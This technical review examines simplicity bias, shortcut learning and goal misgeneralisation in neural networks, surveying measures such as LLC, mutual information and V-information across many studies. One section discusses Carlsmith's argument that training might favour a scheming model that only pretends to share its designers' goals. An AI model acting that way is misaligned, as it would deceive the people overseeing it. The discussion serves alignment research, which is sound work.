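Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if returns lie between 0 and 1 and distinguishing levels make up at most a share ε of the mix, some policy within the margin still pursues the proxy. This policy loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss over the mix is at most ε. Under the second objective, a policy that ignored the cheese would face mostly distinguishing levels and have high regret. They prove that every policy within the margin then comes within ε of the best return on any mix of the available levels.

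In Elliott and colleagues' grid, the corner policy has a regret of 0.37 when the cheese is placed at random in 60% of episodes. If that share fell to 1%, the policy's regret would be about 0.006. An opponent who always put the cheese below and to the right of the mouse would make the corner policy fail every time.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues pursued the second objective with methods that store the levels where the agent's estimated regret is highest and train it on those. One method also makes small edits to the stored levels. In the corner mazes, training on a fixed mix led to goal misgeneralisation unless around 10% of levels were distinguishing. All the regret-based methods avoided it when only 1% were. The editing method, when given exact regrets, avoided it at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%, in this and two other environments.

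The guarantee assumes that the opponent can find distinguishing levels and that the reward in them is correct. When the mix contained no distinguishing levels, the regret-based methods failed too, unless the edits could create some. Regret estimates can also be wrong, because the best possible return on a level is usually unknown. In a task about collecting keys to open chests, the researchers estimated that return from the best return the agent had achieved so far. Agents rarely did well by chance on the distinguishing levels, so the estimated regret on these levels was low. The editing method then did worse than training on a fixed mix.

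None of these proofs assumes that the proxy is simpler. They show that if the proxy fails rarely enough, misgeneralisation is possible whatever the agent's inductive bias, but not which of the permitted policies training will find. Choosing levels by regret penalises the proxy more without making it more complex.

### A goal as a program and a goal in parameters

The LLC estimates concern the parameters of whole networks, while claims about goals often concern how simple the goal itself is. In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of simplicity that such claims tend to conflate. *Re-writing simplicity* depends on the length of the program you would get by writing the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. *Parameter simplicity* depends on how many parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. Carlsmith mostly uses parameter simplicity,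 because it doesn't require choosing a programming language and because parameters are a resource that training has to allocate.

The two measures can disagree about the gridworld. The direct policy takes only a few lines to program:

- If the cheese is higher, go up, and if it is lower, go down.
- Otherwise, go left or right towards it.

A program for the phase-2 policy is about as long:

- If the cheese is to the left in the same row, go left.
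- Otherwise, go up, or left if already in the top row.

Any difference between these programs is so small that the choice of language could reverse it, but the LLC estimates differ by a factor of 2.6. The estimates are relevant to parameter simplicity because each parameter that the data fully determine adds 1/2 to the exact LLC. Estimates of 126 and 329 therefore correspond to about 250 and 660 such parameters, out of roughly 200,000 in the network.

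That gap of about 400 parameters reflects differences in perception and skill as well as any difference in the complexity of the agents' goals. A direct agent has to work out where the cheese is relative to the mouse in every position and be able to move in all four directions. The corner agent needs only two directions and can usually ignore the cheese.

Carlsmith is interested in advanced models that already have those abilities. He considers the argument that training might favour a model that only pretends to share its designers' goals, because such a model could have whichever goal is simplest. He expects a simpler goal to save only a small share of the model's parameters. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as "honesty", each concept takes at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the network.

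Even that overstates the saving, because a capable model would need to understand honesty whatever its goal was. The only extra parameters it would need are those that direct its behaviour at one concept rather than another. In a model with 2^50 concepts, a 50-bit label can pick out any one of them, so at one parameter per bit, a simpler goal would save around 50 parameters. Carlsmith offers this as an aid to intuition and expects the details to be tricky, since nobody knows how a network would store such a label.

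The gridworld experiment can't test this estimate, because its agents learn to see, move and pursue a goal all at once. A closer test would start with an agent that can already go to any cell on request, then train it on episodes where the cheese is always in the corner. An agent that learned to go to the corner and one that learned to go to the cheese would then differ mainly in their destination, so the gap between their LLCs would mainly reflect that difference.

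## Information measures, and image shortcuts that are not simple

Information measures deal only with perception, unlike the LLC of a gridworld agent. They describe how much of the input a network keeps, or how much processing it needs before a feature becomes easy to read.

### How much of the input a network keeps

Let X be a network's input and Z the internal representation that the network computes from it. Their *mutual information* is the number of bits that Z reveals about X:

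I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about the input and H(X|Z) is the uncertainty left once Z is known. Identifying one of 1,000 equally likely images takes 9.97 bits. If Z records only whether the image has a white patch, and half the images do, 500 candidates remain. That leaves 8.97 bits of uncertainty, so I(X;Z) is 1 bit. If Z records which of ten equally common digits the image shows, I(X;Z) is 3.3 bits.

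According to the *information bottleneck* theory, a network learns to keep the information it needs to predict the label and discard the rest. In *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022) reasoned that a shortcut lets a network discard more. They put a small white patch in one corner of every even MNIST digit in the training set and trained a model to tell even digits from odd ones. I(X;Z), the mutual information between the input and the network's representation of it, rose at first and then fell sharply. Once it began to fall, the loss on digits without patches went up.

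They then varied the share of even digits with the patch from 50% to 100%. The rule "even if there is a patch" is right on 75% of the training images when half the even digits have the patch, and on all of them when every even digit has it. The more reliable the patch, the lower the value at which I(X;Z) settled. With face photographs, I(X;Z) also settled lower when all the men in the training set had black hair and all the women had blonde hair than it did without this link.

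These values rely on several approximations. For a single ordinary network with continuous inputs, I(X;Z) is usually infinite, because the output is an exact function of the input. Adnan and colleagues instead considered an infinite collection of infinitely wide networks with different random starts. For a given image, the outputs of these networks follow a bell curve, which makes the information finite. The calculation uses the *neural tangent kernel*, a function that describes how training on one example changes the output on another. It gives only an upper bound on I(X;Z). They computed this bound on 1,000 images for the partly reliable patches and 100 for the faces. They were interested in how the value changes during training, not in its exact size. They also note that researchers still dispute how well the information bottleneck describes deep learning.

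A low I(X;Z) also doesn't mean that the network has learned a simple rule. A network that keeps only its answer, even or odd, has an I(X;Z) of 1 bit whether it got the answer from a patch or from the handwriting, because mutual information measures how much the network keeps, not how hard that was to compute. A low value is also hard to use as a warning sign, since I(X;Z) fell much less when the patch was only partly reliable, as most real shortcuts are. To recognise a value as low, one would then need a similar dataset without the shortcut for comparison.

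### Information that a limited reader can use

An encrypted message contains the same information as the original, but a reader without the key can't use it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a measure that reflects this difference. They first fix a *predictive family* V, the set of models the reader is allowed to use. Each model f gives probabilities for Y, either after seeing x or without any input (written ∅). The reader must always be free to ignore the input. Then

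H_V(Y) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](y) over the models in V,

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) over the models in V,

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

The last quantity is the *V-information* from X to Y. If V contains every possible function, it equals ordinary mutual information.

In LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR data, for example, the first two inputs together carry 1 bit of mutual information about the label. But a reader who can only take a weighted sum of these two inputs and turn it into a probability does no better than guessing, and so has 0 bits of V-information. If we also give this reader the product of the two inputs, the V-information rises to 1 bit, even though the inputs already determine the product. Computation can therefore increase V-information, although it can't increase mutual information.

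Researchers also use V-information to measure how hard a dataset is. *Data Checklist* (2024) treats a dataset with more V-information as easier for a given model family. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls the measure "observer-relative". V-information depends on the choice of model family, just as Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of programming language.

### Ten thousand features of one network

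Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, used V-information to score features inside a trained network. Their reader is a *linear probe*, which tries to predict a feature z from a weighted sum of the values in one layer. If a probe can already do this in an early layer, the network needed little processing to compute the feature. With n layers, and f_ℓ(x) for the values in layer ℓ, the complexity score is

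K(z) = 1 − (1/n) · Σ I_V(f_ℓ(x) → z).

For these probes, the V-information is the feature's variance times R², the share of the variance that the probe explains. If the variance is 1, K is therefore one minus the average R². A feature that is readable everywhere scores 0, and one that is readable nowhere scores 1. Here are two features with invented values of R² in a network of four layers:

| Feature | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | K |
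|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue sky | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.075 |
| Whiskers | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

The network was a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, with an accuracy of 78.9%. Fel and colleagues split the 2,048 values in its penultimate layer into 10,000 features, ten for each ImageNet class. Rebuilding the layer from these features left more than 99% of the network's predictions unchanged. The researchers scored every feature on 20,000 images, grouped similar features into 150 clusters, and inspected 30 of them:

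- **Simple:** sky, sea, grass, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermark text.
- **In between:** parts of people, trademarks and signs of poor image quality.
- **Complex:** ears, curves, whiskers and insect legs.

To find out when the network learned each feature, they tested how well a probe could read it from the penultimate layer at earlier stages of training. Simple features tended to become readable sooner, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 between a feature's complexity and how late it became readable.

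The network's score for a class is a weighted sum of the features, so the researchers could measure a feature's importance directly as the average size of its contribution to that sum. After one pass through the training data, importance had no clear relationship to complexity. After 90 passes, the most important features were mostly simple. The complex features still mattered as a group, since accuracy fell noticeably as the researchers removed them.

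This may reflect a preference for simple features, but there are other possible explanations. The most important 1% of features got simpler during training, meaning that a probe could read them from earlier layers. Fel and colleagues suggest that the network finds shorter ways to compute the features it relies on, in which case a feature may be simple because it is important. But they extracted a new set of features at each stage, so different features may have become the important ones. Frequency also matters, because importance is averaged over images and a common feature such as sky will tend to score higher than a rare one.

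The score assumes that each layer makes a feature as easy as possible for a linear probe to read. Fel and colleagues say this assumption is clearly false early in training, when K can be too high. A probe also shows only that a feature can be read from a layer, not that later layers use it.

They didn't sort the features into intended ones and shortcuts. Their examples fit some familiar shortcuts, since the grass behind a cow is simple for this network and ears are complex. But an intended feature, such as the yellow of a lemon, can be simple too.

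### Shortcuts in the fine detail of images

Any image is a sum of low-frequency waves, which make up the broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves, which make up fine detail such as fur. Earlier work found that networks trained to predict numbers learn low frequencies first, which might suggest that shortcuts are low-frequency too. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) tested this on classification in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*

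They made four datasets of artificial images, each with four classes, and divided the frequencies into four bands. In each dataset, one class used a single band, which was the lowest in the first dataset and the highest in the last. The other classes used three or four bands. A ResNet18 learned the single-band class first every time, even when it contained only the highest frequencies. What the network learned first depended on which frequencies best set a class apart.

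For photographs, they used ten ImageNet classes and looked for *frequency shortcuts*, small sets of frequencies that are enough to make a network choose a particular class:

1. Remove one frequency from all images of a class, and record how much the loss rises.
2. Repeat for every frequency, and keep the 5% whose removal raises the loss most.
3. Filter every test image, from all ten classes, so that only those frequencies remain.
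4. Count how many images of the class the network still recognises, and how many other images it now puts in that class.

If both counts are high, the network is following those frequencies whatever else the image showed. Some of the results were:

| Network | Class | Recognised in full images | Recognised after filtering | Other images put in the class after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Zebra | 96% | 80% | 11.8% |
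| ResNet18 | Container ship | 94% | 54% | 18.9% |
| ResNet18 | Trailer truck | 96% | 6% | 0.2% |
| VGG16 | Container ship | 96% | 70% | 42.0% |
| ResNet18, trained to emphasise shape | Siamese cat | 96% | 98% | 54.7% |

With full images, these networks put at most 2.2% of other images in any of these classes. The zebra shortcut was a texture. The cat shortcut was based on shape and appeared in a network trained on images whose textures the researchers had replaced.

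Wang and colleagues also built an out-of-distribution test from drawings, paintings, toys and other unusual images of related classes, with horses in place of zebras and fishing vessels in place of container ships. ResNet18 classified 3% of the horses as zebras, compared with an average of 37% across the ten pairs of classes. The researchers conclude that it had learned the zebra's stripes but not its shape. They are probably right, but rejecting horses isn't a mistake, because stripes also distinguish zebras from horses. The network also confidently labelled a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra, which is better evidence of a shortcut.

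These results are evidence that shortcuts don't have to be low-frequency, but not that they are complex. Wang and colleagues attribute frequency shortcuts to simplicity bias, although they judged the complexity of their artificial classes by eye and didn't measure the complexity of the trained networks.

The word "frequency" also has two meanings. *Neural Redshift* uses it for how quickly a network's output changes as its input changes, while Wang and colleagues use it for the pattern within one image. A rule that is simple by the first measure can still detect a high-frequency pattern in an image. For example, to detect fine stripes in a fixed position, a network can add the pixels where the bright stripes should be and subtract the rest. That rule is linear, so its total variation is zero. If the stripes can be anywhere, a convolutional network can still detect them with small filters,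 whereas to recognise a horse's outline it must combine information from distant parts of the image. Fine texture is therefore probably simple for the network, even though people easily overlook it.

### Predictive features that people cannot see

An *adversarial example* is an input altered very slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network give a wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such alterations exploit features that really do predict the label. For labels y of +1 or −1, they call a feature f *useful* if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, and *robust* if the average stays above zero after an adversary has made the most harmful small change allowed to each image. Features that are useful but not robust help a network on ordinary images and can mislead it on altered ones.

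To find out whether a network can learn from these features alone, they built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a target class, such as cat.
3. Alter the image slightly until the network answers "cat". To a person it still shows a dog.
4. Label the altered image "cat".
5. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on *unaltered* images with their correct labels.

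In one version, they chose each target class at random. In the other, they followed a fixed rule under which, for example, the target class for every dog was "cat".

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

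Guessing would get 10% on CIFAR-10. The result in the second row could be partly due to the visible features, because the alterations may have shifted these slightly towards the target class. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Goh that found a small effect of this kind.

The fixed-target version is more informative because it is a case of biased data with two cues. Visible dog features and invisible cat features both predict the label "cat". The unaltered test images are an out-of-distribution test. A network that relies on the visible features would classify a real photograph of a dog as "cat", while one that relies on the invisible features would classify it as "dog". Relying on the visible features would make almost every test prediction wrong. The actual network got 43.7% right, so it often used features that no person would use, although visible ones were available.

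Whether these features count as shortcuts depends on what the designers want. The features keep working on ordinary new photographs but fail on photographs that someone has deliberately altered. A designer who wants the network to use the same features people use would call these unintended.

It is also unclear whether they are complex for the network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes them as noise-like and meaningless to humans, but people can miss a feature because it is faint, even when a simple rule detects it. For example, a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, and a checkerboard pattern can mark half of them plus and half minus. In pictures of cats, we add 2/255 to every plus value and subtract it from every minus value, and in pictures of dogs we do the reverse. Nobody would notice the change, but a network could detect it by adding up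 the plus values and subtracting the minus values, a linear rule that takes one line to program. If the values otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the sign of the result gives the right class about 96% of the time.

However, when Fel and colleagues added random noise to images, they found that features with higher complexity scores varied more. Features that are easy to disturb may therefore tend to be complex for a network, although random noise is much less damaging than a change chosen by an adversary. Ilyas and colleagues didn't measure complexity, and their images contain no cue whose complexity is known in advance, such as the watermarks Marty and colleagues used.

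People can sometimes detect these features too. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses experiments in which people agreed with the machine's labels well above chance on adversarial images made by two methods.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) narrowed the original claim in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They repeated the experiment with relabelled images and again found that the networks generalised to the original test set. But they argue that some adversarial examples exploit a blind spot in one particular network rather than a predictive feature. To separate the two kinds, they trained four more networks from different random starts and checked whether an alteration also changed those networks' outputs, because they expected a real feature of the data to affect all of them.

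They also tried flipping, cropping, rotating and recolouring the altered images. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label 95% of the time, but examples built to fool only one network kept it 4% of the time and went back to the correct label 86% of the time. Blind spots were common among the weakest attacks, while stronger attacks mostly used predictive features. Fooling one network therefore doesn't show that it has learned an invisible shortcut. Crawford and colleagues say that networks are predisposed to learn the most simplistic features, but they don't score how simple these features are either.

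### Availability without complexity

In the experiments so far, the preferred feature could have been simpler, more predictive, or a stronger signal. Hermann and colleagues separated some of these possibilities in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. Each artificial example has two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut. The sign of the core feature matches the label 90% of the time, so its predictivity is 90%. The shortcut is no more predictive than the core feature. The researchers multiply each number by its own scale, place it along its own random direction in a space of 100 dimensions, and add the two resulting vectors to get the network's input. A larger scale makes a feature more available.

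They measured reliance on a scale from −1, for a classifier that follows only the core feature, to +1, for one that follows only the shortcut. They defined the *shortcut bias* as the network's reliance minus that of the best possible classifier, since the two features are correlated and some use of the shortcut may be justified.

When both features were equally predictive, networks preferred the one with the larger scale. With a big enough difference in scale, they preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive, and one such network had a shortcut bias of 0.53. The bias grew with depth. It was small in linear networks and larger in networks with ReLU or tanh units.

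Complexity doesn't readily explain this preference, because a network can recover either feature by taking a weighted sum of its inputs. Making the shortcut 64 times larger doesn't change the form of the rule. In a fully connected network, dividing the weights applied to the shortcut by 64 restores the original outputs. Every solution for the original data therefore has a counterpart for the rescaled data with the same outputs and the same exact LLC, yet training now favours a different solution. A score that penalised large weights would favour the larger feature, which needs smaller weights, but the penalty would reflect the units of the input rather than the structure of the rule.

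Availability depends on more than scale. The researchers also hid features behind layers of random nonlinear functions, and hiding the core feature more deeply than the shortcut increased the bias too. Deeper hiding makes the core rule more complex, so simplicity can be one reason a feature is available.

They also analysed very wide networks with one hidden layer. A linear network showed no bias towards the more available feature. A ReLU network was more sensitive to whichever feature had the larger value of a·μ, where a is the scale and μ is the distance of the class averages from zero. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to μ = 1.28 and one of 85% to μ = 1.04, so the network would be more sensitive to the less predictive feature if that feature's scale were more than 1.24 times the other's. A feature with a predictivity of 60% would need a scale about five times that of the 90% feature.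 These figures are only a rough guide, because the proof assumes that examples of the same class lie very close together, in which case both features would predict the label almost perfectly.

Hermann and colleagues then used images of a circle and a square, whose colours carried the two features. ResNet18 relied more on the larger object's colour, even when that colour was less predictive. On Waterbirds, networks relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. They classified birds on mismatched backgrounds more accurately when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of background or took away the background's colour. Neither a large coloured circle nor a small coloured square is complex for a network or a person, but the larger shape affects more pixels.

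*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) drops the assumption that examples of a class lie close together. It analyses linear networks on clustered data, where most examples are in clusters for which the shortcut works. Suppose there are four clusters, two with 45% of the data each and two with 5% each, and their centres are at distance 1 from the origin in perpendicular directions. If the clusters have no spread, the trained network gives all four directions the same weight. If the variance in each direction is 0.5, a large cluster's direction gets a weight of 0.47 and a small cluster's gets 0.09. The directions are equally simple, and the difference in weight comes from the number of examples in each cluster.

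They also proposed a measure of availability in real networks, based on how closely a set of labels matches the patterns learned fastest under the neural tangent kernel. On Waterbirds and on photographs of blonde and dark-haired people, a pretrained ResNet-18 had higher availability for the shortcut labels than for the correct ones. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the researchers found the shortcut labels by inspecting the trained network's predictions, since training tends to align a network's kernel with whatever the network is learning. They add that the measure can miss a shortcut when the correct label itself depends on a stronger one.

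Their test with patches on MNIST digits avoids the first problem, because they chose the shortcut themselves. They varied the patch from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels, and larger patches were more available. A program that checks one pixel is no longer than a program that checks 49, so the smaller patch was less available without being more complex to describe.

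## Why a simplicity score does not show what a network has learned

Some problems, such as the effect of rescaling on flatness or the difficulty of estimating an LLC, affect only certain measures. Others would remain even if researchers could compute every score exactly and agreed on a language for describing rules.

### Different rules with the same score

Suppose a network has four yes-or-no inputs, where the first gives an object's colour and the fourth its shape. In the training data these two always agree, so the network sees only 8 of the 16 possible inputs. It can fit them by copying either the first input or the fourth. Both rules have a Lempel-Ziv score of 12 on the full list of 16 inputs, but they give opposite answers to all 8 inputs missing from the training data. We therefore can't tell from the score alone whether the network follows colour or shape.

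A rule and its opposite also get the same score, because swapping every 0 and 1 in a list of answers leaves the same repetitions in place. A network that gets every answer right therefore gets the same score as one that gets every answer wrong. The formula can give the 65,536 functions of four inputs at most 13 different scores, so on average more than 5,000 functions share each score.

Scores for parameters have the same problem. Suppose a network receives colour and digit as two numbers, and its training data contain only red 0s, coded (0, 0), and green 1s, coded (1, 1). If the network follows colour, swapping the weights on its two inputs makes it follow the digit instead. The two numbers are equal in every training example, so the swap doesn't change the loss at the solution or anywhere near it, and flatness, volume and the LLC are the same for both networks.

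With real images, colour and shape usually get different scores. But inferring from a score that a network uses colour requires already knowing what each candidate rule would score, and the network may follow a rule that is not among the candidates. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) paired each handwritten digit with two kinds of photograph and used the kind of photograph as the label. The digit 1, for example, always appeared with a car or a cat. The trained network used the digit to narrow the answer to two classes, then used the photograph to choose between them. When a 1 appeared with a dog in the test, the network nearly always answered "cat". Knowing the scores of a pure digit rule and a pure photograph rule would not reveal this combination.

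### Two training sets and two scoring sets

One way to compare a shortcut with the intended solution is to train one network on biased data and another on unbiased data, then score each on its own training set. The networks may well follow different rules, but their scores could also differ because the unbiased labels are harder to fit, because training ended at different losses, or because one network trained for longer.

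Scoring both networks on both datasets separates some of these effects. Let s(T, S) be the score of a network trained on data T and scored on data S, with B for biased and U for unbiased. The obvious comparison is s(U, U) − s(B, B), which we can split into two parts:

s(U, U) − s(B, B) = [s(U, B) − s(B, B)] + [s(U, U) − s(U, B)].

The first bracket compares two networks on the same data. The second compares one network on two datasets, so it can't reflect any difference in what the networks learned.

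We can calculate all four scores in a small enough model. Suppose colour x₁ and digit x₂ are each +1 or −1, the label equals x₂, the model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the loss is squared error. In the biased data, x₁ always equals x₂, so the loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)². In the unbiased data, x₁ and x₂ are independent, so the loss is w₁² + (w₂ − 1)².

Training on unbiased data leads to the digit solution, w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. On biased data, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, so the result depends on the start. Starting from w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.5, it reaches the colour solution, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. (Starting from zero, it gives both cues a weight of 0.5.) The LLCs of the colour and digit solutions are:

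| Network | LLC on biased data | LLC on unbiased data |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, trained on biased data | 1/2 | 1 |
| Digit, trained on unbiased data | 1/2 | 1 |

If we scored each network only on its own training data, the digit solution would appear twice as complex as the colour solution, but the columns show that the two are equally complex on each dataset. The gap arises entirely because the unbiased data fix both weights, while the biased data fix only their sum.

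The top-right score needs an adjustment because the colour network gets half of the unbiased labels wrong, so it is not at a minimum of the loss and has no LLC there in the usual sense. One solution is to compute each network's loss against its own answers instead of the correct labels. The colour network's loss is then (w₁ − 1)² + w₂², which gives an LLC of 1.

The design does not remove differences in loss or training time. For example, in a classifier with a single weight, inputs of +1 and −1, and the logistic loss, the second derivative of the loss is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the classifier gives the correct label. This is 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so further training that raises p from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the solution about nine times flatter without changing any of its answers.

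### A fair comparison

A comparison that controls for these differences would go as follows:

1. Use a single architecture, and train the networks in pairs with the same starting weights and the same order of examples.
2. Compare the networks when they have the same loss on shared data. Harder labels take longer to fit, so this usually means unequal amounts of training. Scoring the networks at several points in training shows how much that matters.
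3. Score both networks on the same examples, first from the biased data and then from the unbiased data.
4. Repeat with several random starts. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 50, a difference of 50 between two single networks means little. With 25 networks of each kind, the standard error of the difference falls to about 14.
5. Use more than one measure, such as one for the outputs and one for the parameters.
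6. Give every network an out-of-distribution test, and group the networks by the rule they follow, not by the data they trained on.

The last step matters because networks trained on the same data can learn different rules, as Li and colleagues' bracket networks did. Comparing such networks avoids the problem of different training data. The comparison is possible only when biased training produces both rules, which rarely happened with the coloured shapes in Scimeca and colleagues' experiments.

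### Features that a network encodes but doesn't use

An out-of-distribution test shows which rule a network follows, but the network may also contain the features needed for another rule. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on bird photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird. The network's *worst-group accuracy*, its accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it did worst, was 38.4%. When they placed the test birds on plain grey backgrounds, the same network reached 94%, almost as high as a network trained on grey backgrounds.

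The network had evidently learned to recognise the birds but relied too much on the background when it could see one. This suggested a cheap repair. A network's last layer takes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers compute. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers fixed, discarded the last one, and trained a new one on a small set of images with all the groups equally represented. The worst-group accuracies on four standard datasets, whose training data did contain some exceptions, were:

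| Dataset | Unintended cue | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI (how two sentences relate) | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Mentions of social groups | 55.6% | 70.1% |

In Waterbirds, the new layer has about 4,000 of the network's roughly 23.5 million parameters. A score that covers the whole network could therefore change very little even when the network's worst-group accuracy rises by 18 percentage points. Scores also differ in whether they count unused features. The exact LLC ignores a feature that has no effect on the loss anywhere near the solution, while Fel and colleagues' complexity score depends only on how early a feature becomes readable.

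ResNet-50 had already trained on ImageNet, so it may have learned to recognise birds before it saw the biased data. That can't explain a second result, which came from networks without earlier training. Kirichenko and colleagues joined simple digits to more complex images, much as Shah and colleagues had done, and made the digit a perfect predictor of the label. The trained networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. When the complex half showed clothing or a second digit, a new last layer could still recover the intended feature well. It was less successful when the complex half was a photograph of a car or truck, unless the training data included some examples where the digit didn't match the label. A network can therefore learn a complex feature without using it in its predictions, although it can also fail to learn the feature.

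### What last-layer retraining shows

Earlier work had found that retraining the last layer helped even when the new data seemed as unbalanced as the old. This suggested that retraining itself might favour the intended feature. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* by varying group balance separately in the two stages of training. Retraining clearly helped only when the second dataset was better balanced than the first, and it hurt when the balance was worse. They also found that some methods that seemed not to need balanced groups were balancing them indirectly, for instance by giving more weight to examples that the first network got wrong.

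So the information about which cue to prefer comes from the new data. This is consistent with the claim that the network had already encoded the intended feature, and Hill and colleagues accept that retraining depends on the network having learned both features in the first stage.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) dispute that retraining is enough to remove the shortcut. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, they tested it on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases included a coloured patch on the skin, and none of the malignant cases did. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64% to 86%, but accuracy on benign lesions without one fell from 94% to 78%. Among the units that the new layer used most, some responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise. Le and colleagues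 found this using maps of the regions that activate each unit, which they caution may be inaccurate.

In Du's experiment with digits and photographs, retraining the last layer raised accuracy from 49% to 68%, while a network trained only on the photographs reached 88%. Du suggests that the earlier layers had lost some information about the photographs. But they may instead have kept it in a form that a new last layer could not separate from the digit.

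Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, provide evidence for this second explanation. Many image networks average each feature over the whole picture just before the last layer. If a feature responds to the digit in one place and to the photograph in another, the average mixes the two. To measure how much a network depends on each cue, they replaced the photograph with one from another example and recorded the change in output, E_core, then did the same with the digit to get E_spu. Their score is the average of

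E_core / (E_core + E_spu),

written as a percentage. A score near 100% means that the network depends almost entirely on the photograph.

Ordinary training gave 69.9%, and retraining the last layer raised this to 81.6%. Replacing the averaging with a module that could weight parts of the picture differently, and training it together with the last layer, gave 95.2%. This is close to the 95.6% of a network trained on data where the digit predicted nothing. Since the earlier layers stayed fixed, they must already have contained most of the necessary information about the photograph. Whether an intended feature appears to be missing can therefore depend on how much of the network is retrained.

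### Early layers and late layers

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) traced the extra errors caused by biased data to different parts of the network. For one dataset, they blended a handwritten digit into the corner of each CIFAR-10 photograph. The digit matched the photograph's class in at least 127 of every 128 images in the biased version and was random in the clean version.

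They divided each network into six blocks of layers. They then trained hybrid networks, in which the earlier blocks learned from one version of the data and the later blocks from the other. All the blocks trained in parallel from the same starting weights, and the batches of examples differed only in the bias, so the amount of training was the same. For the last layer of a ResNet-18, their averages imply roughly these error rates on clean test images:

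| | Last layer trained on clean data | Last layer trained on biased data |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier blocks trained on clean data | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Earlier blocks trained on biased data | 9.3% | 25.3% |

A last layer trained on biased data does almost no harm if the earlier blocks come from clean training, presumably because those blocks don't make the digit easy to use. If the earlier blocks come from biased training, the last layer accounts for most of the damage, since training only that layer on clean data removes 16 of the 21 extra percentage points.

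Tsoy and Konstantinov distinguish *encoding*, in which earlier blocks make the unintended feature available to later ones, from *forgetting*, in which the network loses or stops using the intended feature. They conclude that encoding happens mostly in shallow layers and forgetting mostly in deep ones. Across three datasets and four architectures, the last layer accounted for 67% to 88% of forgetting under the stronger bias. But "forgetting" is a misleading word for the last layer's share, because a clean last layer can still use the intended feature. Only the remaining 12% to 33% could reflect information that the earlier blocks have lost or made harder to use.

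It is also only roughly right to say that networks encode shortcuts in shallow layers. On the watermarked photographs, most of the encoding took place in the first four of the six blocks, but on CelebA, where the unintended cue was gender, the fifth block contributed around 60%. No single block accounted for all the encoding or forgetting in any network, so a score for one layer, such as the relative flatness of the last layer, can miss much of how a shortcut forms.

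### Grokking

A low score is not necessarily a warning sign, because the simpler solution may be the better one. This seems to be true in *grokking*, where a network reaches near-perfect accuracy on its training data but fails on new examples for a long time, then improves abruptly as training continues. The network first memorises the examples and later finds a rule that generalises, which seems to be the simpler solution, although both fit the training data.

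Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a prime, such as 53. They estimated the LLC throughout training in 100 runs from different random starts. It rose to a peak while the networks were still failing on new examples, then fell as accuracy on those examples rose sharply. Accuracy on the training data barely changed during this period. The memorising solution therefore had a higher LLC than the one that worked on new examples, so treating a low LLC as a sign of a shortcut would have cast suspicion on the wrong solution.

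This comparison avoids several of the problems above because the architecture and data stay the same throughout. However, the amount of training differs, and a second measure diverged from the LLC late in training. The trace of the Hessian, a common sharpness score, rose and fell with the LLC until the networks generalised. After that, the LLC kept falling, indicating simpler networks, while the trace began to rise, indicating sharper ones, with no visible change in accuracy.

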